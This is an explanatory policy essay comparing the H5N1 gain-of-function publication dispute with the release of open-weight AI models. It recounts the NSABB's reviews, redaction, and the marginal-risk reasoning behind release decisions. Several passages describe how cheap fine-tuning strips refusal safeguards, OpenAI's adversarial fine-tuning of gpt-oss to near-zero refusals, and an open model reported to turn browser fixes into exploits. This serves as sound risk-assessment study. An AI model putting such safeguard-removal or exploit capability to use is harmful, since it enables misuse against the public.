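# What the gain-of-function publication dispute teaches about releasing open-weight AI models

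## The two bird flu papers and the release of model weights

In the gain-of-function publication dispute of 2011 and 2012, governments, the World Health Organization (WHO), journal editors and virologists argued over whether two journals should publish the full details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The term covers much of ordinary biology, and Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, blames its vagueness for a decade of confusion in American policy. Here the term means only experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

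A similar argument in artificial intelligence is about whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can take back a paper or a set of weights once it is published. Biologists faced this problem first and tried several remedies, whose results are on record.

### What the two groups did

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that began infecting people in 1997, when 18 fell ill and six died. By May 2012 the WHO had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a US Congressional Research Service report (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Nearly all of these people had caught the virus from poultry. The virus was very deadly, and only its difficulty in passing from person to person prevented a pandemic.

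Nobody knew whether this was a fixed limit of the virus or just luck. Some experts reasoned that if H5N1 had not adapted to people in 15 years, it never would. Governments had reason to spend more on vaccines and drugs against H5N1 if this adaptation was likely, and could spend the money elsewhere if it was impossible.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to learn which genetic changes would let H5N1 travel through the air between mammals, and how those changes would affect the severity of the disease. In *Dual Use Research of Concern*, his testimony to the US Senate, Fauci (2012) explained that health officials could use the findings to watch for the same changes in wild viruses, and researchers could use them to check whether existing drugs and vaccines would still work.

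Both groups used ferrets. Infected ferrets cough and sneeze, expelling droplets that can carry the virus to other animals, and their airways have cellular features like those of humans (Devitt, 2012, *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day*, University of Wisconsin). The researchers kept the animals in separate cages, so a virus that reached the neighbouring ferret had travelled through the air. Fauci called the ferret a useful but imperfect model. A virus that spreads among ferrets may behave differently in people, and no one can run the experiment on people to find out.

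The two groups worked independently and used different methods, and both succeeded with a small number of genetic changes. Their results showed that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but not how likely it was to do so in nature.

It was much less clear how dangerous the new viruses were. Kawaoka's, a hybrid with a human flu strain, did not kill the ferrets, and an existing vaccine and an antiviral drug both worked against it. Fouchier's virus had a worse reputation. In December 2011, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service passed on reports that the new strains were lethal to ferrets as well as easily transmissible (CIDRAP News, *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011). By July 2012, Gottron and Shea were describing Fouchier's strain as less transmissible than seasonal flu and milder in its effects, though some official reviewers had not accepted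 that reading. Participants in a WHO meeting on the papers noted that neither study was designed to measure severity or the degree of transmissibility, so for most of the dispute people were debating how to handle a hazard that had not been properly measured.

All the money for the ferret work came from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which Fauci directed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes both studies as subcontracts under a single NIAID award to a flu research centre at Mount Sinai School of Medicine. The Gates Foundation and Japanese agencies supported other parts of Kawaoka's study.

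Fouchier sent his Dutch research to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka sent his American research to *Nature*, a British one. No single government therefore had authority over all the laboratories, funding and publishers involved.

### From submission to print

NIAID staff who learned of the results thought the work might count as dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. They sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for review.

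The US government set up this board in 2004, and it first met in 2005. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, it has up to 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and takes up questions at the government's request. The board can only give advice, and Epstein points out that it had no legal authority to stop the papers or require changes to them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which the board advises and which had funded the experiments, also had no authority over what journals print. When a journal held something back in the following months, it did so because its editors had agreed to.

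Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Controversial bird flu study published* (2012) gives the date used below for Kawaoka's submission. The later dates are from the US National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the record of a workshop they held on the affair.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | Kawaoka submits his paper to *Nature*; Fouchier's goes to *Science* the same year |
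| Autumn 2011 | The NSABB reviews both papers |
| 20 December 2011 | The US government announces that it has asked the authors and journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work |
| 20 January 2012 | Flu researchers, Fouchier and Kawaoka among them, announce a 60-day pause in such experiments |
| 16–17 February 2012 | A WHO meeting in Geneva comes out in favour of full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public |
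| 29–30 March 2012 | The NSABB reads revised versions and reverses its advice |
| 20 April 2012 | HHS tells the journals that it agrees |
| 2 May 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| 22 June 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |

The December request was for redaction, meaning publication without the details that would let others repeat the work. Nobody involved could recall an earlier case in the life sciences. The board had faced a similar choice in 2005, over a paper on rebuilding the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and had allowed the details to be published. The journals delayed publication in 2012 but never printed a redacted version. Fouchier's paper also needed an export licence from the Dutch government.

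The board's members did not think their reversal had settled much. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, quoted a colleague in his Senate testimony: "We have only kicked this can down the road" (Keim, 2012, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*).

### What a developer releases

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and turns the result into new text. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights little by little until the output improves. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but it produces a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training.

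A developer can give the public access to a model in two ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud firm's servers, and users send requests and get back only the answers. The host can log requests, block some of them, close accounts or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Users run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

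Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, avoid the more familiar term "open source" because developers of many supposedly open models withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. But a person needs only the weights to put a model to a new use. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce against someone who already has the file. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence prohibited.

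Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that the model's drafts follow the hospital's format. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, because a model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same numbers as everything else it has learned. Özcan and colleagues say that removing them takes minimal money and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards with changes that looked harmless and that standard tests often missed. Some firms let customers fine-tune hosted models too, but that work runs on the firm's servers, where the firm can inspect the data and refuse the job.

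### What "irreversible" means in each case

In February 2012 the viruses could still be destroyed, because they were in freezers in a few secure laboratories. The WHO meeting in Geneva seriously discussed destroying them, though it saw no purpose in doing so. The methods could not be destroyed once they were published, because a journal can retract a paper and delete it from its website but cannot make readers forget what they read or collect the copies they saved.

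Model weights, like the printed methods, cannot be recalled once they are released. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button" because people can copy and pass on the file indefinitely. Hugging Face, the main website where developers post open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. A developer who regrets a release can take down the original page, but the copies on other people's disks will still work. If a flaw comes to light a month later, the developer can post a corrected version, but no one has to switch to it.

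A firm can take a hosted model offline in an afternoon and stop further use of its service, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo everything, since users keep the answers they have received, and a thief who had copied the weights would have much the same access as if the firm had released them openly.

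A developer or journal that waits can still publish later, but publication cannot be undone. This is an argument for delay, not for permanent secrecy, and Keim defended the redaction request in those terms in December 2011. He told CIDRAP News that it was unrealistic to think the details would never get out. "This is not censorship, this is a request to postpone," he said, and he hoped the delay would give work on vaccines and drugs a head start.

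But delay keeps information from people who would have put it to good use, and the time is wasted if nobody builds the defences. Whoever withholds the information also has only partial control over how long the delay lasts. Two groups on different continents had made H5N1 spread between ferrets, by different methods, and had written up their results in the same year. Holding back one paper would not have kept the knowledge scarce for long if other laboratories were that close behind. By the time the government made its request, newspapers had already reported the most important fact, that it could be done.

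### The first comparisons with AI

AI researchers began to borrow from biology in earnest around 2019, prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which could write news articles and stories. In February of that year, OpenAI published a report on the model but released only a small version of it, citing concerns about malicious use. Critics called this futile or a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages over nine months while it studied misuse with outside organisations. It found little evidence of misuse and released the largest version in November. The February release resembled what the NSABB had wanted for the flu papers, which was to announce the findings and withhold the part that others could use.

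Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to identify what the two sides of that dispute disagreed about. The sides differed over how much harm misuse would do, compared with the harm of leaving powerful systems to a few rich laboratories. They also differed over whether holding back works when another group may soon build and release the same thing. Finally, some people wanted to practise on weak systems because they expected far more dangerous ones soon, while those who thought such systems were a long way off saw less need for practice.

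Whittlestone and Ovadya also distinguished between what a developer releases, when, and to whom. The remedies from the flu dispute fit this scheme rather well. Redaction changes what is released, a moratorium changes when, and restricted access changes who gets it. Whittlestone and Ovadya did not discuss the H5N1 papers, but drew on general practice in biology and in computer security, where people who find a flaw often keep quiet about it until a defence is ready. They liked the idea of reviewing risky projects at the start, as medical ethics boards do, but noted that much AI research aims at very general abilities, which makes a project's possible harms hard to predict.

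*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) is mainly about a paper on predicting prison sentences from Chinese court records, and it uses Fouchier's experience with H5N1 to ask who should decide whether such work gets published. Leins, Lau and Baldwin praised OpenAI's staged release but noted that it was voluntary and that not every organisation could afford to do the same. They also wrote that the comparison with H5N1 had limits, because algorithms were unlikely to spread like a virus or to kill, and export controls did not cover them in 2020.

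GPT-2 is a weak model by present standards, and both papers dealt with harms that were still mostly forecasts. Neither examined biology's remedies one by one to see which would work on a downloadable model, which is the question here. Those remedies are formal review of risks and benefits, redaction, restricted access, export licences, moratoria, and control through funders and journals. Each depended on particular facts about virology in 2012, some of which are easy to overlook. Redaction works only if an editor can cut out the dangerous part and leave the rest useful. A journal's delay matters only if the authors need the journal, and a developer needs only a website to release weights.

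## How the biosecurity board weighed publication

For both of its reviews of the ferret papers, the NSABB worked from guidance that it had written itself, years before the papers existed.

### The 2007 guidance

The board proposed a framework for handling dual-use research in 2007. The part about publication, NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, starts from a presumption of openness, under which any restriction should be "the rare exception rather than the rule". A reviewer who suspects a problem works through a list of questions, which come to roughly this:

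1. What information does the paper contain, and how much of it is new?
2. Could someone misuse it directly to threaten public health, farming or the environment? If it is dangerous only in combination with other knowledge, is that knowledge already available?
3. How soon could the misuse happen, how much skill and equipment would it take, how many people could it affect, and do countermeasures exist?
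4. What good could the information do, and how soon?
5. Do the benefits of communicating it outweigh the risks?

If the reviewer finds no risk, the review ends. Otherwise the reviewer chooses what to print (everything, everything with added explanation, or a version without certain details), when to print it (now, or once an agreed condition is met), and who may read it (everyone, selected people with a need to know, or nobody).

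The guidance has no scale for scoring the answers and no rule for combining them. The board admitted that any such evaluation is subjective and depends on the reviewer's knowledge and experience. It also conceded in a footnote that most scientific journals do not consider limiting who may read a paper, though it would ask two journals to do this in 2011. A reviewer could ask most of these questions about an AI model but could not answer the first, because nobody can read a file of weights and list what it contains.

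The board took up its first real case, the rebuilt 1918 flu virus, before it had written any of this. US health officials defended the 2005 decision to publish in full partly by arguing that the techniques were not new, so anyone with the will and the means could already do similar work. *Science* printed the reconstruction with an editorial by the Nobel laureate Phillip Sharp. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he suggested that people might be reassured by the number of agencies involved in the decision.

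Two years later the board's guidance listed the rebuilt 1918 virus as an example of work that might be dual-use research of concern. Keim later wished the board had spent longer on the 1918 work. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, he said that the case raised many of the same issues as H5N1 and that he had "some regrets" because of its effect on policy.

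### The first finding

On 12 October 2011, eight board members received the H5N1 manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them afterward. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls, and on 21 November they recommended redacting the manuscripts. The government made the recommendation public a month later.

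The members explained their reasoning in a joint statement in January 2012, which the National Academies reprinted. They wrote that assessing the risk meant considering the intent and ability of people who might want to do harm, and how well prepared the public was for an attack or an accident. They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" because H5N1 could cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918 if it spread easily between people and remained as deadly. They understood that one of the new viruses had kept its severity.

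This argument rested more on the size of the harm than on its likelihood. CIDRAP News reported that Keim conceded terrorists were unlikely to use the virus, but feared that if they did, they could introduce a virus that seemed not to exist in nature and might keep evolving towards a pandemic. The board also worried that publication would encourage more laboratories to work with such viruses, making an accident more likely, though a later review, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, describes this as a secondary concern at first.

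The members thought most of the benefits of publication came from the headline result. Governments that knew H5N1 could adapt to mammals could prepare for it without knowing the methods. Redacting the methods would therefore keep most of the benefit and remove most of the danger, so the board voted unanimously for redaction.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first opposed redaction as a slippery slope. He changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work, and told Scientific American that he did not want to "put a recipe out there". In 2005, officials had cited the familiarity of the techniques as a reason to publish. Both inferences are reasonable. Withholding a standard method keeps less from experts, who could work it out anyway, but more people can follow the recipe if it is published. Which effect is larger depends on how many people could follow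 the recipe but could not have devised it, and nobody had counted them.

### The WHO panel and *Nature* disagree

The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012, including flu researchers, people directly involved in the two studies or their publication, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. In their report, also in the National Academies volume, they opposed redaction for several reasons. The mutation data would help laboratories that monitor flu recognise important changes in wild viruses, and might help with vaccines. A knowledgeable scientist could work out what the redacted versions left out. Nobody had a practical way to pass the missing details to the right people and keep them secret from everyone else.

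The panel's task was narrower than the NSABB's. The organisers told participants to find practical solutions for access and for managing the viruses, not to debate the wider social questions. The panel accordingly favoured full disclosure "from a public health perspective" in its report. Most participants were academic flu researchers, who knew the science best but also had the most to lose if governments began restricting papers like these.

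*Nature*, which had sent a representative to Geneva, took much the same view in an editorial a few days later. Its editors thought withholding the papers posed a greater risk to human health than publishing them, according to CIDRAP News' *Nature calls for publishing full H5N1 studies, pending safety review* (2012). They pointed to evidence that wild viruses already had some of the mutations, and called the biosecurity objections "too general and hypothetical" to justify blocking publication. But they agreed to wait for a review of laboratory safety.

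*Nature* also commissioned an independent assessment of risks and benefits, which concluded that the journal should publish Kawaoka's paper in full. Gottron and Shea report that the editors then ruled out redacting key details in any future paper or sharing them only with chosen readers. The editors had a fair point about the board's case, even though a journal has an interest in publishing a famous result. The board's members had described a catastrophe in general terms, without estimating how many people could cause it or explaining how.

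### The test and the votes of March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which manages the board and is NIAID's parent agency. Members read the revised manuscripts in silence for two hours, heard from both authors and reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two hours. They deliberated for a day before voting.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the test the board applied. The board supports unrestricted communication of research unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose "a significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety, or unless the risks are so great that no benefit could justify them.

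This standard differed from the one in the January statement, which had simply weighed harm against benefit. In 2007 the timing of a threat had been one consideration among many, but in March 2012 it became part of the threshold. A paper that might help a weapons programme ten years later could fail the January test and pass the March one, unless a reviewer invoked the second ground. In a short statement after the meeting, however, the NSABB (2012) referred to an "immediate" risk instead of a near-term one and left out the second ground. The board did not specify in either document how long "near-term" or "immediate" is. The choice of word could decide the case for a virus that might take a skilled group a year or two to reproduce.

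All the members present voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's the vote was 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions, after some scientific clarifications. The two sides gave these reasons:

| Question | The 12 in the majority | The 6 in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse Fouchier's data soon? | No. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | Yes. The viruses spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the strain they came from. |
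| Would the data help surveillance? | Yes, probably. Knowing the mutations could improve monitoring, risk assessment and decisions on vaccine stockpiles. | Not soon. Wild viruses may evolve differently, and watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones. |
| What about cooperation between countries? | Withholding the data could damage it, and preparing for a pandemic depends on it. | It is essential, but the benefits of publishing would probably not arrive in full in the near term. |

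The first row is a factual disagreement about how sick the new virus would make its host. Another experiment might have settled it, but the board had to vote on the evidence it had. Keim said that even the 12 were uneasy about this uncertainty. They also attached a condition that the paper should not include any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both deadly and airborne. The two sides were therefore closer in principle than the vote suggests. Both would have withheld a recipe for such a virus, but they disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper contained one.

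The minority's second argument is stronger than it may look. A list of mutations helps with early warning only if someone collects samples from birds and farm animals, sequences them quickly and acts on the results. The six members wrote that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus in real time before it had spread. The majority wrote mostly about what the data "may" do, and acknowledged that the ideas needed more research.

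### What had changed since the autumn

The board had more information in March, and it also had fewer options.

Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers to clarify their results and explain the benefits and safety measures more fully. In Geneva they had made clear that the viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which some people had not understood. This convinced everyone on the board to support publishing Kawaoka's paper on his hybrid virus. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He told Scientific American that he had seen no data showing that the mutants were any less virulent than the original virus.

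The board also saw unpublished field data on how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in the wild. These data strengthened the case for publication, because the closer wild viruses already were to the laboratory ones, the more useful it was to know what to look for, and the less secrecy would do to prevent a pandemic. Gottron and Shea note that each of the mutations Fouchier's group identified had been found in natural H5N1 viruses, though not all together. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that Kawaoka attributed the board's reversal to a better understanding of this point. He had been able to explain how few further changes the circulating viruses needed.

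Then there was a classified briefing on security. Outsiders cannot judge it, and the members who heard it disagreed about its quality.

Finally, the board lost the option it had chosen in the autumn, which was to redact the papers and share the details selectively. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system for such sharing in any reasonable time. Redaction without that system would have kept the mutations from the health officials who were supposed to use them. It could also have endangered a 2011 agreement under which countries provide flu samples in return for a share of the benefits. Members understood that they could now vote only for full publication or for none.

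Because of this last change, the board in March was comparing full publication with no publication at all, whereas in the autumn it had compared full publication with redaction. A member who ranked redaction first, full publication second and suppression last throughout would have voted for redaction in November and publication in March without learning anything new about the virus. Keim and several other members still preferred controlled access. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the experiments should never have received funding, called the reversal a practical decision. Much of the information was already public, he said, and the rest would probably leak.

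Gottron and Shea observe that the board never stated the relative importance of the factors it considered, so it is impossible to say how much each change contributed. Collins wrote in April that the information had clear value for public health and did not appear to enable direct misuse. He did not mention there that the alternative was no longer an option.

### Osterholm's complaint

Two weeks after the meeting, *Science* published a leaked letter from Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota who had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. The letter was addressed to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, and its central charge was that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The fullest account is *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for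 board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes, but Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* also quotes the charge.

Osterholm thought that officials wanted a way out of an awkward position and had arranged the meeting to provide one, though he did not allege a sinister motive. The experts who told the board how hard the work would be to repeat did the same kind of research themselves, so they had a stake in the answer. Nobody who did frontline H5N1 surveillance came to say whether the mutation data would help with it, and nobody presented data on whether it would help with vaccines. Osterholm called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, because it left out the risk that careless scientists would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories. Fouchier had also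 told the meeting that he had a further result that was not in the paper, and Osterholm expected the argument to start again with the next manuscript.

Patterson answered point by point in a letter dated 25 April, which CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises. She wrote that NIH had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and had no record of any comment from Osterholm or any suggestion about whom to invite. She added that a US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance and control. She also said that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality, that most of them had judged that the papers would not directly enable an attacker, and that many had found the briefing thorough. 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reports her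 statement that NIH was interested in the result, but "there was no 'right answer'" towards which it had tried to steer the board.

Patterson's reply answers the charge of deliberate steering well, since Osterholm had a week to object to the agenda and apparently did not. It is weaker on the conflict of interest, which did not depend on anyone's intentions. NIH had paid for the experiments, managed the board, and funded many board members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of biting the hand that fed him had crossed his mind, though he said he had voted according to his conscience. Fauci called the idea that his institute would take revenge on members "preposterous".

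Three of the six dissenters criticised the process in public. Relman said he had not had time to assess new data that no one had yet peer reviewed. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, called for an independent presidential commission with its own staff and budget, in which an agency that had funded research could play only a limited part in discussing it. She also described a problem with secrecy that neither letter had dwelt on. Members could not correct leaks and false reports without breaking confidentiality, so the board lost credibility over things it had not done.

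### When waiting pays

The board never put numbers on any of this. Two years later, after accidents at American government laboratories, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group demanded a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" before anyone created more potential pandemic viruses. Epstein recounts that a rival group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research often has unexpected results, which makes its risks and benefits hard to assess accurately. Even invented numbers can show which disagreements matter. The calculation below is illustrative, and neither the board nor its critics used it.

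Suppose that someone must choose between releasing an item now, which could be a paper or a set of weights, and waiting to learn more about it. Let

- p be the chance that the item is dangerous,
- q the chance that waiting reveals the danger if there is one,
- r the chance that someone else releases an equivalent anyway,
- H the harm that a dangerous item does once it is out,
- B the benefit of releasing it, and
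- c the cost of waiting.

Waiting changes the outcome only if the item is dangerous, the delay brings this to light and nobody else releases the same thing. The chance of all three is p × q × (1 − r). In that case the holder keeps the item back, which avoids the harm H but gives up the benefit B, for a net gain of H − B. The holder pays the cost c whatever happens. So waiting pays when

p × q × (1 − r) × (H − B) > c.

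Suppose p = 0.05 and, in any common unit, H = 100, B = 10 and c = 2. If waiting is certain to reveal a danger and nobody else will release an equivalent, then q = 1 and r = 0, and the left side is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. That is more than 2, so the holder should wait. If q and r are both 0.5, the left side falls to 1.125 and the holder should release, even though the item is just as dangerous. At those values of q and r, the holder should wait only if p is above about 0.09 or H is above 170.

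The formula assumes that an item is either dangerous or harmless, that the three chances are independent, and that lives, knowledge and delay can be measured on one scale. It also assumes that a rival's release would do as much damage as the holder's own. Because it uses only averages, a person who would accept a worse average outcome to avoid any chance of a catastrophe should wait more often than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out the head start for vaccines and drugs that Keim hoped for. Including it would make H smaller.

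The dispute over Fouchier's paper fits these terms fairly well. The minority's estimate of p was higher than the majority's, and its estimate of B was lower, at least in the near term. The WHO panel thought that the missing details were easy to work out, which amounts to a high r, and that withholding data from countries with H5N1 had a high c. The months of delay also produced information, but it was mostly reassuring. The formula assigns no value to reassurance, because a holder who learns that an item is safe still releases it, only later.

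For open-weight models, much depends on r, the probability that a similar model will be available anyway. If one is already on the internet, r is close to 1 and waiting achieves almost nothing. This is why some people judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already possible. But a developer who wants to release has an incentive to overestimate r, and r also depends on what developers expect of each other. If each one releases because it expects the others to, their high estimates of r will turn out to be correct.

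### The record since 2012

The case for publishing Fouchier's mutations was largely that they would help people watch for a pandemic. Some experts had doubts from the start. CIDRAP News reported in February 2012 that Richard Webby, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, thought the research important, "but not for vaccine purposes". Osterholm had heard from experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere that the data would not fundamentally change surveillance in the affected countries without major new resources. Even Kawaoka thought it more important to scan viruses for dangerous traits than for particular mutations.

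The H5N1 outbreak in American dairy cattle was close to what the six dissenters had predicted, both about the weakness of surveillance and about the virus following a different path in nature. US officials first confirmed H5N1 in cows in March 2024, after veterinarians investigated herds that were eating less and giving less milk. Genetic analysis later dated the virus's jump from birds to cattle to late 2023 or early 2024, so it had been spreading unnoticed for some time. It was discovered because cows fell sick, and no one had identified it beforehand by checking wild viruses against a list of mutations. It also seems to have spread between cows largely through milk and milking equipment, a route that the ferret experiments did not examine.

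The mutation data did prove useful after the discovery. Laboratories compared virus samples from cows and infected farm workers with lists of genetic changes that earlier studies, including the two ferret papers, had linked to adaptation to mammals. This helped officials judge how close the virus was to spreading between people, and in the outbreak's first year they found no evidence that it was doing so. The benefit was smaller than early warning, and it went mainly to government and university laboratories, the kind that would have qualified for the details under the restricted scheme the board originally wanted. The broad finding, that H5N1 can adapt to mammals, would have been public even in a redacted paper.

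There is no publicly known case of anyone using either paper to make a weapon, and supporters of publication can fairly say that the worst fears of 2011 have not come true. But such an attack was always expected to be very unlikely in any one year and disastrous if it happened, so a run of years without one is weak evidence about the risk. If the chance of misuse were 1% a year, there would still be an 87% chance of seeing none in 14 years. At 0.1% a year, that chance would be almost 99%, so the record so far hardly distinguishes between two risks that differ tenfold. Even at 5% a year, the chance of seeing no misuse would be about 50%.

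Failed attempts would probably stay hidden as well, since the people behind them would not announce them and a government that discovered one might classify it. The lack of misuse might also be due to the mildness of Fouchier's virus, which nobody could have counted on when the board voted. If the virus was as mild as he later reported, his paper was never much use to an attacker, and the lack of misuse is weak evidence about what would happen after the publication of a more dangerous result.

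## How developers and governments weigh the release of weights

The NSABB could read the papers it was judging, but a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has to test the model to learn what it can do. The developer must then decide how much of any resulting danger it would be responsible for. Developers who explain these decisions in public mostly rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models, books and the internet.

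### What marginal risk measures

The idea entered AI policy through a short brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, and a longer paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses. The paper blamed much of the quarrel over open models on studies that each examined a different part of the problem, and it proposed a complete analysis. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting convened by Columbia University, lists the steps, which amount to this:

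1. Specify who might misuse the model, and for what.
2. Work out how large that risk already is without open models.
3. Work out which defences already exist.
4. Show what releasing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

The marginal risk depends heavily on the second and fifth steps, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some computer crime. With a search engine and ordinary software, 10 succeed. With the best open model now available, 30 would succeed, and with a new model, 33 would. The new model adds 3 successes if the baseline is existing open models, and 23 if the baseline is the search engine. If defenders also use the new model and fix half the vulnerabilities before criminals reach them, successes fall to about 16, and the release has made things safer than they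 were with the existing open model. A developer could report any of these results as the marginal risk.

Marginal risk also has to be remeasured for each generation of models. The 2024 paper found the evidence weak for several kinds of misuse, and cited automated search for software flaws as a case where the added risk was low. That was reasonable for the models of the time. In October 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

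### Policy in Washington

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA compared the risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and existing technology. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that point, but did not rule out later ones. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

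President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models as a way to spread American technology and left developers to decide whether to release weights.

In a September 2026 opinion piece, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wrote that what the government should do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. He wanted the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. The loudest argument has been between companies. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants more American open models, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants more caution, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model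 and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that refusal rates describe the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will alter it first. They set out to measure how dangerous anyone could make gpt-oss.

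OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the test. The first, about absolute risk, was whether attackers could train the larger model to what OpenAI calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but left that out of the test because gpt-oss was far below the threshold.

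Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not enough of either to build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best internal methods to train copies of the larger model until the copies hardly ever refused requests and were as capable as possible in each field. OpenAI did not release these copies.

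The researchers compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might trick a hosted model into providing. This baseline favors release, because a real attacker would have to get past o3's safeguards and avoid losing the account.

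The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, clearly ahead on one test and close to at least one rival on each of the others. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The altered model scored about the same as o3 on these, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1.

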